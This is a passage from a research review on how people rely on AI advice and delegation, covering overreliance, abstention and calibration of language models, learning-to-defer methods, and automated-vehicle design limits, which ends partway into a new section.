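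With AI, participants' average confidence was 74, so answering was reasonable given how sure they were, but that confidence was misplaced because they were right only 17 per cent of the time. Without AI, their average confidence was 38, yet they declined only 21 per cent of the questions, so if anything they answered too readily. This suggests that AI inflated people's confidence rather than lowering the confidence they needed before answering, although averages can hide large differences between people and participants rated their confidence only after answering. If inflated confidence is the cause, telling people that they are free to say "I don't know" will achieve little, because they believe they know the answer.

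People with little confidence in themselves can also come to rely on a system that seems only moderately good. This is reasonable if the system handles unusual cases better than they do, but they often have no evidence either way. They may know that they have never seen such a case, but not whether the system's developers had any examples of it.

Checking a system that is nearly always right is seldom worth the time. If it makes one mistake in 200 cases and each check takes five minutes, a person spends almost 17 hours checking for each mistake she finds. Most people will check less after a while, and may keep up the habit when conditions change and mistakes become more common. Shaw and Nave also mention a study in which doctors who had regularly deferred to AI during endoscopy became worse at making diagnoses without it. People who lose skill in this way are less able to correct the system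 in exceptional cases.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested how people respond when an accurate system becomes less accurate. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time for 72 images. Its accuracy then fell in three steps to 45 per cent before returning to 90.

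Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a measure of how well people tell two categories apart, on which guessing scores 0. Participants' d′ fell from 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was bad, then recovered when the advice improved. They reported somewhat less trust at the end of the bad period, so they had noticed something. But they did no better after the bad period than before it, which suggests that they had not learned to recognise wrong advice. Even during the bad period they scored higher than the 0.95 they had averaged alone, though by then they had also had more practice.

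### What remedies achieve

Explanations might help people reject bad advice by showing what a recommendation is based on. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about half the participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. On easy biographies, participants with highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than those without. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies participants with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the corresponding change in accuracy was not statistically significant.

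Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use such an explanation only if they already have a good idea of the answer. Someone who is unsure whether a biography describes a surgeon has nothing to compare the highlighted words with, so they can't tell that the AI relied on the wrong ones. Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. Zhang and colleagues cite a maze-solving study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in harder mazes for this reason.

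Highlights also cannot mark a fact missing from the input. An explanation might show a doctor the asthma pattern, but it cannot show that a patient has just stopped taking an important medicine if nobody recorded it.

Liu and colleagues tested explanations that let people change the input and see how the prediction changed. Participants found the AI's help more useful in the tasks with criminal records, but their performance did not improve. They were more likely to treat age and race as important, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Exploring a model can therefore strengthen an existing prejudice as well as reveal the model's errors.

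Making people decide before they see the advice gives them an answer to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of arrest predictions, deciding first brought the rate of reliance closer to the ideal but didn't help people see which recommendations were wrong.

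Deciding before seeing the system's answer should be most useful when the person knows a relevant fact and might forget it after reading a fluent answer. It can't help much if the person has never seen the film and would only be guessing.

A simpler measure is to tell people to be sceptical, as many chatbots' disclaimers do. Peters and Scharlau gave all participants the same basic information about the AI's strengths and possible errors. They advised one group to use the AI and the other to use it cautiously, deciding for themselves when to rely on it.

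The cautious group gained slightly less from the advice, with d′ rising by 0.85 on average compared with 0.89 for the other group. Caution reduced the benefit of correct advice, and this effect is fairly certain. It also reduced the harm from wrong advice, but by a small amount that could easily be chance. The overall effect varied between the four parts of the study, and the instruction seemed to help in one part and do harm in another.

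We would expect this if people learn from a warning that the system makes errors but not where it makes them. They then override it more often in ordinary cases as well as in exceptional ones. A warning that the system is unreliable for patients with asthma would be more useful, but somebody has to know about the problem first.

Training can also fail when it covers how to use a system but not which tasks the system handles badly. In the consultant experiment, some participants received a short introduction to using GPT-4 effectively. On the case designed so that GPT-4 would fail, they did worse than consultants who had GPT-4 without the introduction.

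In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind each prediction. Before the main task, some of them practiced finding the AI's errors on eight reviews. They corrected the highlights, marked the AI's advice as right or wrong, and then learned whether they had been correct. The practice made them rely on the AI less, but it did not improve their estimates of its accuracy or help them rely on it more appropriately.

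The practice may have misled participants. The AI was right on only half of the practice reviews but on 80 per cent of those in the main task. He and colleagues chose the lower figure to encourage critical thinking without revealing how good the AI was. Someone who took the practice as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance, and would have had good reason to ignore it. The study is therefore a poor test of error practice in general, but it suggests that training made up mainly of failures can teach people to distrust a good system.

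### Too little reliance after visible errors

People sometimes abandon a system after seeing it make mistakes, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called "algorithm aversion". Their participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for instance about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

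Such aversion can lead to more errors. In the earlier example the system was right in 90 per cent of ordinary cases and the person in 80 per cent. If she stops using it after one embarrassing mistake, she makes ten more errors in every 100 ordinary cases.

People can also rely too little on a system that hasn't failed dramatically, as did the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people who receive advice typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's, so they find it striking that their own participants deferred so much. One difference is that people in advice studies usually start with an estimate to defend, whereas many of the film participants had none. The same person may therefore give a system too little weight when she already has a view and too much when she doesn't.

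People also notice some errors more readily than others. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people rated an AI as less accurate when it made its mistakes on easy cases than when it made them on difficult ones. Wrong answers to easy questions are easy to spot, so a chatbot that fails at simple counting may lose a user's trust at once, but most users will never find out if it invents the colour of a cartoon turtle. People can therefore come to distrust a system on tasks where it is usually right and they could catch its occasional mistakes, while still trusting it on questions where it has no relevant knowledge.

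Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A tight limit on adjustments keeps people from making forecasts much worse in ordinary cases, but it would also stop them from correcting the forecast for the man with the broken leg.

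## How the limits of a system's domain can be set or detected

People often fail to notice when a case is outside a system's domain, so developers have looked for ways to stop the system from advising on such cases. The system can withhold an answer when its confidence is low, or a separate model can select cases to send to a person. People can also set in advance the conditions in which the system may run. Each method needs some sign that a case is exceptional.

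### Chow's rule

A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow, whom *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejected cases, worked out when it should do so. Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer only when

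1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c.

If an error is ten times as bad as having a doctor review the case, the system should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. If an error is a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

The rule depends on the system being calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Developers check this by grouping answers to test questions by confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

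Current language models often fail this check. According to *Jev in Medicine* (2026), when three models gave their answers on one medical benchmark a probability of at least 0.9, they were right 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would have released all of these answers, although fewer than 90 per cent were correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a larger gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

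If a system consistently overstates its confidence, a developer can correct the figures, for example by relabelling 98 per cent as 82. This does not help much if the system gives nearly every answer the same confidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, because no threshold can then separate the good answers from the bad.

A system's confidence can be badly calibrated and still help show which cases it is more likely to get right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62 per cent, but it solved only nine (10 per cent). It solved three of the nine problems to which it gave a chance of 80 per cent or more, but only six of the other 78. Someone with time to check only a few proofs would do well to start with the nine with the highest estimates, but should not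 expect most of them to be right.

### Why confidence can fail in exceptional cases

Calibration is an average over the test cases. In the earlier example, out of every 100 patients, the pneumonia model was wrong about the five with asthma and right about the other 95. If it gives every prediction 95 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, and Chow's rule with c = 0.1 releases all 100 predictions, including the five wrong ones.

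The relation between a system's confidence and its accuracy can also change when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this with models that interpret images of the Earth. On clean data, discarding the least confident 10 per cent of predictions improved the accuracy of the rest. As the images became less like the familiar ones, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, the discarded predictions were right more often than the ones kept.

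Out-of-domain detection tries to identify inputs outside a system's domain by measuring how unusual they are. A developer might compute each new case's distance from the most similar training cases, then choose a cut-off that flags, say, 5 per cent of ordinary cases. The system abstains on any case beyond the cut-off, even if its confidence score is high.

A detector that flags exceptional cases produces many false alarms when exceptions are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are exceptional, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary cases. Among 10,000 cases, it flags 80 exceptional ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only 14 per cent of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable if each review takes little effort, but reviewers who find nothing wrong six times out of seven may stop looking carefully.

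An unusual input is also an imperfect sign of a wrong answer. A chest X-ray from a new machine may look strange but be easy to read, while a model that has seen hundreds of patients with asthma may still misjudge the next one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes an alternative by Kamath and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict when a question-answering system would be wrong. The predictions improved when the separate model's training included some questions from outside the system's domain, but a developer has to know what kind of outside questions to collect.

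### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why language models invent answers. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from patterns. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

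The other reason is how developers grade models afterwards. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never lower than the 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour those that guess.

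Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 for 90 per cent.

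Training can use a similar idea. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model states a confidence p with each answer, and a user can then choose the threshold below which it abstains. One version of the reward is

v − (p − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.21 through the second term if it states 0.7, but 0.30 if it always states 1, so training favours the accurate figure. The reward can teach this only for questions whose answers the trainers know.

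The choice of penalty can change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a factual test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstaining. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but a net score of only 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. That score and its published rate of wrong answers imply that, per 100 questions, it got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and mostly declined the rest. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer to represent an 80 per cent threshold. Under that penalty, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable about −20.

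### Whether language models notice what is missing

A model may decline to answer because it doesn't know a fact about the world or because the user has left out a fact about the case. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, and a reader can tell from the question that it is missing.

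Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made some of these questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question. Models correctly declined to answer nearly every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

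Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing background, or expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Training that rewarded them for reaching a final answer would explain this. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Some current ones abstain far more, but that alone does not show that they abstain in the right cases. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic science. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. In a second version, another wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining became the only correct choice.

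| | Abstained, right answer present |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Three Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

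Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as a mistake, which seems too harsh. A model that does not know the finding may be right to abstain even when the answer is on the list, and it cannot tell whether the answer has been removed. But the test shows that a high rate of abstention proves little. Astra had the best overall score, 54 per cent, while a program that always abstained would have scored about 50, since abstaining was correct for half the questions.

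### Handing a case to whoever is likelier to be right

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as fixed, but handing a case to a person helps only if the person is likely to do better. Learning to defer takes this into account. A developer collects past cases with their outcomes and the decisions people made, then trains a model to estimate how often the system and the person are right about cases with a given set of visible features x. Call these probabilities s(x) and h(x), and let m be the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The case should go to the person when

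h(x) − s(x) > m.

Suppose m is 0.02. If the system has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the person has a 60 per cent chance, the system should keep the case. If the system's chance is 92 per cent and the person's is 99 per cent, the person should take it. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the system would hand over the first case and keep the second.

This method can find a gap that nobody has explained. If doctors in one town know about a local health hazard that the records omit, they may do better than the system with patients from that town. The deferral model can then learn to send those patients to the doctors based on address alone.

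A deferral model can also learn to assign cases wrongly if the outcomes it learns from measure the wrong thing. If it treated the survival of the pneumonia patients with asthma as proof of low risk, it would count the doctors' worries about them as mistakes and assign those patients to the system instead of the doctors.

### Advising only when advice should help

In a related approach, the person makes every decision and the system controls when advice is shown. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. Each participant assessed 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each would violate the terms of pretrial release. The advice was an algorithm's estimate of the same risk. Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 earlier predictions to predict when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be better than the person's.

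Participants first made their own estimate. The second model then used the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's estimate to determine whether to show the advice. Other groups always saw the advice, never saw it, saw it at random, or saw it exactly when it was better than their own estimate, which requires knowing the outcome. In the table, the first score is 1 minus the average squared error, and the second is 1 minus the average error.

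| Advice shown | Squared-error score | Plain-error score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was better | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The second model showed advice for 37 per cent of the defendants. It was right about whether to show or withhold advice 74 per cent of the time, and people with this selective advice did about as well as the algorithm alone. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they adopted the exact advice in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for people who always saw it. In the random group, too, people who received less advice followed it more.

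Constant advice also changed the judgments people made before seeing it. Without advice, participants gave a risk of zero in about a tenth of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their average prediction. Participants who always saw the algorithm's advice, which never gave a risk of zero, almost stopped giving zeros themselves, while those with selective advice continued to.

The improvement came with an increase in one kind of error. When Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30 per cent as high risk, selective advice reduced the share of harmless defendants rated high risk from 38 per cent under constant advice to 23 per cent. But it also raised the share of violators rated low risk from 42 to 51 per cent. A court that cared mainly about missed violators might prefer constant advice.

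The participants were not judges and had no private facts about the defendants. The second model was therefore trained on data in which an estimate far from the algorithm's could not reflect special knowledge. If a judge gave such an estimate because she knew something important, the model might treat it as an error and show her the misleading advice. Avoiding this would require either training examples in which people had such knowledge or a way for the judge to say that she has it.

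In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) gave people information that the algorithm lacked. Their 1,083 participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew only the applicant's role, while the algorithm had data only on personality type. Every engineer was a good hire, as were 60 per cent of sales applicants and 40 per cent of communications applicants.

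One algorithm recommended whatever was best for all applicants of a given personality type. Another ignored the engineers, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway, and recommended whatever was best for the rest. This changed the advice for one personality type from "hire" to "don't hire". Two others made no recommendation for personality types where the participant's knowledge of the role was the better guide.

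| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best for all, sometimes withheld | 78.8% |
| Best for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Best for non-engineers, sometimes withheld | 80.1% |

The best possible algorithm acting alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time, so three of the designs beat both people and the algorithm. The most successful design always gave a recommendation, so withholding was not essential. An ideal user would have done best with the last design, making only one mistake in 25, but real participants may have found it too complicated. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

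McLaughlin and Spiess could design around the private fact because they knew what it was and how it affected the answer. A hospital can do the same for a known gap such as asthma, but not for a broken leg that nobody thought of.

It takes less foresight to show the system's uncertainty and let the person decide whether to rely on it. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in photographs. Everybody saw an AI's ranked suggestions, and about half also saw the probability it gave each one. Those who saw probabilities were right 57 per cent of the time, and the others 52 per cent. The AI's first suggestion was right 59 per cent of the time, so neither group was right more often than if they had always accepted it.

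Participants said they knew more about animals than plants. For animals, the probabilities made more knowledgeable people less confident, which brought their confidence closer to their performance but did not clearly improve accuracy. Accuracy improved mainly for plants, where people knew less and probably relied more on the AI. The study therefore gives little support to the hope that experts will get better answers by combining the system's uncertainty with their own knowledge. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and few may have been real experts.

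### Limits fixed in advance

Before an automated vehicle drives, its developer specifies the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain. The developer tests the system in these conditions, and the vehicle then uses maps and sensors to check whether it is still inside them. If it isn't, a system that relies on a driver hands back control, while a driverless car has to reach a safe stop by itself.

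A written limit does little if the system keeps working outside it. In 2016, a car using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for limited-access roads, which have no such crossings, but the driver could still use it on this highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and named Tesla's design as a contributing factor. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

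A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. Tesla told the investigators that limits of this kind did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. Drivers can see roadworks that a map does not show, but Tesla's argument holds only if they also know the system's limits and stay alert. The Board concluded in both cases that the driver had relied on the automation too much.

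The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in a separate investigation of Autopilot that it closed in 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It mainly criticized Autopilot for being permissive while doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Using maps to restrict Autopilot to approved roads would not have solved that problem, since drivers can stop paying attention on those roads too.

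Waymo's driverless taxis had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of the cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. According to Waymo, its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for a reply. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

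On this account, a dark traffic light was a foreseen condition, and the arrangement for handing over failed. Exceptional cases often arrive together because they have a common cause, and a reviewer who is available on an ordinary day may not be available then. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute. They cope easily with ten requests a minute from scattered faults, but if a power cut raises this to 100, the queue grows by 60 every minute. Abstaining also does more harm at such times, because a car that waits at a junction is an obstacle, so c, the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule, is highest just when the system is most likely to abstain.

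### Which gaps each method can catch

The methods differ in which of the four gaps in domain awareness they can catch:

| | Abstention | Learned handover or selective advice | Limits fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing case facts** | If the input shows that something is missing | If visible features go with the hidden fact | If somebody foresaw the fact and requires it as an input |
| **Changed conditions** | If inputs look different, though confidence alone is unreliable | After enough cases from the new conditions | If somebody foresaw the change and can measure it |
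| **Wrong target** | No | Only if its training uses the right outcome | If somebody checks the target and restricts the system's use |
| **Unstated purpose** | If the request is visibly ambiguous | Rarely | If the limits name the permitted purposes |

A method that looks only at the system's inputs cannot detect a fact that those inputs don't reflect. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but two have stopped taking a medicine without telling anyone. Any rule the system applies to the records must flag all 100 patients or none. The system may correctly estimate that its recommendation has a 98 per cent chance of being right for a patient with such a record. With c = 0.1, Chow's rule will then release the recommendation for all 100, including the two patients it could harm.

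Kalai and colleagues exclude from their theory mistakes that can't be detected from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition does not count this as an error, so a model that met all their confidence targets could still make this mistake.

Asking users questions can bring out facts they might not mention otherwise. An owner who wants a prednisone dose for her dog has to give its weight for the dose to be calculated. But unless she is asked about other illnesses, she may not think to add that the dog has diabetes, which prednisone can make worse.

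## What the person who delegates needs to know

Delegation always requires some knowledge of the domain, though it would be pointless if it required all the knowledge it is supposed to replace. The owner of the diabetic dog needs to know that the diabetes matters, but not the right dose of prednisone.

Someone who delegates a task to an AI system has to know enough about the domain to describe the task and supply the relevant facts. She may also need to know enough to check the result, which often takes less knowledge than producing it. For example, someone who cannot solve an equation can still substitute the answer and see whether the two sides match. She also needs some idea of how well she would do the task herself and where the system tends to fail.

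How much the person who delegates needs to know depends on whether she delegates fully, takes the system's advice or checks its work. When she checks its work, the system does the whole task and she tests the result before using it.

| | Full delegation | Advice | Checked work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stating the task and supplying facts** | Essential, unless records supply the facts | Essential, unless she can add the missing facts when she decides | Needed, though a failed check may reveal an omission |
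| **Checking the result** | Not used case by case | Useful | Essential |
| **Knowing her own ability** | Needed to choose what to hand over | Needed to weigh the advice | Needed only for her ability to check |
| **Knowing where the system fails** | Essential | Needed to weigh the advice | Less important if the check is thorough |

A check can replace knowledge of the system only if it would reveal the system's errors. The dog's owner could confirm from a published table that the dose is right for the dog's weight, but the table would not show whether a dog with diabetes should be taking prednisone.

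### Supplying the relevant facts

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without medical training supply facts to a language model. The 1,298 UK participants read descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever source they liked.

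When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, which was no better than the people without a model.

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out facts the model needed. The full case description contained all of them, but in about half of a sample of 30 conversations, the first message left out relevant information. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

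More of the loss came after the models had replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but only about half as many participants gave one in their final answer. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and participants had trouble telling which suggestions were good. They lacked the knowledge to check the suggestions, as well as some of the knowledge needed to ask for them.

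The participants were acting out a written case, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score on a medical exam would not prove that they do. According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do with these models.

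Knowing which facts matter is much easier than making a diagnosis, but it is still domain knowledge. Iakovlev and Liang's theorem on the value of context assumes a patient who doesn't know what any extra fact would change. Many people in this study may have been close to that position, except that nobody was choosing the most helpful facts for them.

### Knowing one's own ability

Someone who hands over only some cases has to judge which ones she would get wrong herself. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues call this ability metaknowledge. They had 449 people sort 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each. One group could pass any photograph to an AI without seeing its answer, and knew how accurate the AI was overall.

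| Arrangement | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI passes photographs to people | 87.0% |

In the last arrangement, the AI delegated to people every photograph for which its confidence was below their average accuracy. Fügener and colleagues calculated the result of this arrangement afterwards, from the answers of people who had labelled all 100 photographs.

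If every photograph had gone to the person or the AI, whichever labelled it correctly, 89.9 per cent would have been right. The AI's rule gained 10 of a possible 13 percentage points, while people who could delegate gained about 2 of a possible 18, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

People delegated fewer of the easiest photographs, as they should have. But among photographs that fewer than 70 per cent of people could label, they were no more likely to delegate the harder ones.

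A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people lacked a good rule for delegating. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group was advised to keep only the photographs they rated 4 and delegate the rest, and for another group the software enforced this rule. Both groups delegated about a third of the photographs, compared with 13 per cent for people without the rule, so they were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose only from 74.8 per cent to 76.7 with the advice and 77.5 with enforcement, which is no better than the AI alone.

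Fügener and colleagues conclude that people did not know what they knew. Their data support this for difficult photographs, where certainty had almost no relation to accuracy from one photograph to the next. Overall, though, people were more accurate when they were more certain. Without the rule, they were right on about 43 per cent of the photographs they kept and rated 1 for certainty, and on about 87 per cent of those they rated 4.

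The rule also has a weakness that better self-knowledge would not fix. Handing over a case you would certainly get wrong can't make things worse, but you may be right about a case you are unsure of. People were right about 68 per cent of the photographs they kept and rated 3. Handing those over helps only if the AI is right about more than 68 per cent of the same photographs, and its average of 77 per cent doesn't show that it is.

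A rough calculation suggests that the AI did much worse than its average on the photographs people handed over. Suppose that the people who received the advice were right on 87 per cent of the photographs they kept. For overall accuracy to reach 76.7 per cent, the AI must have been right on only 57 per cent of the rest. If so, many of the photographs that were hard for people were also hard for the AI, and participants needed to know how accurate the AI was on hard photographs.

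Showing people the right answer after each photograph, along with their own answer and the AI's, did not change how much they delegated or how accurate they were. When the researchers blurred the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent, but handing people the photographs on which its confidence was below 50 per cent still raised the combined accuracy to about 63 per cent. In this task, the AI's confidence remained useful after conditions changed, which is not always the case.

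### Knowing where the system fails

People delegate according to what they believe about a system, whether or not the belief is right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they thought the AI was more likely to be correct, across grammar, travel and image questions. General literacy about AI had no reliable effect. A review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), cites a study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI followed their own assessments more consistently when delegating. Both findings could hold, because people can consistently follow assessments that are wrong.

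More specific information seems to help. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues gave people information about the AI and the task domain before they chose which cases to delegate. People with this information got better results with the AI, and the kind of information changed what they delegated. An earlier version, *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), explains why people might need it. An AI learns from how the data are distributed, which people may not know, while people may have information about the case that the AI lacks.

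A person can also have the right information and apply it to the wrong task. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two imaginary crops would need. They got a useful hint for one crop, which made the prediction easy, and none for the other. For each crop, they saw the AI's past errors and then chose between its prediction and their own.

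In some versions, the AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop, so nobody could expect to beat it there. People delegated that crop 46 per cent of the time if the AI was also excellent at the hard crop, but only 35 per cent of the time if it made systematic errors on the hard one. When random shocks were rarer but larger, the figures were 52 and 41 per cent. Errors on the easy crop could instead make people more willing to delegate the hard one.

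This was a mistake because participants had a separate record for each crop. Someone who has just started using a general language model has less evidence about how it does on each subject. If it invents a quotation before she has seen how it handles tax questions, she has some reason to doubt its tax advice too. That reason should weaken as she learns how well it answers them.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both delegation and advice in 24 quiz matches, in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. At first, the players knew nothing about the agents, not even which models the agents used.

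Some questions went to whoever answered first, and a wrong answer could cost points and shut out the whole team. A team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering these questions on its own. One team asked to mute its AI after it had identified a large-headed man in a colourful top hat as Willy Wonka, with 90 per cent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

Across 387 such decisions, eight of the nine teams gained points by muting the AI. Gor and colleagues estimate that the teams achieved 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew in advance what the AI would do. But 73 per cent of the decisions came too late, when the AI might already have lost points for the team.

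On other questions, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AIs, and then gave a final one. In 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time. This is slightly better than the 77.6 per cent they would have scored by picking the right AI whenever at least one of the two was right.

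The AIs' confidence scores helped little. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by confidence was barely better than chance. One question was which element is halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. Different people had built the AIs, so 93 per cent from one did not necessarily mean more than 87 per cent from another.

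The players learned from experience instead. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early in the tournament and 75.0 per cent later. Feedback worked better here than in the photograph experiment, perhaps because the players were comparing several noticeably different agents and could discuss them. But the questions targeted known weaknesses of AI and people, so failures in ordinary work may be harder to recognise.

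### Delegating by what a person can tell apart

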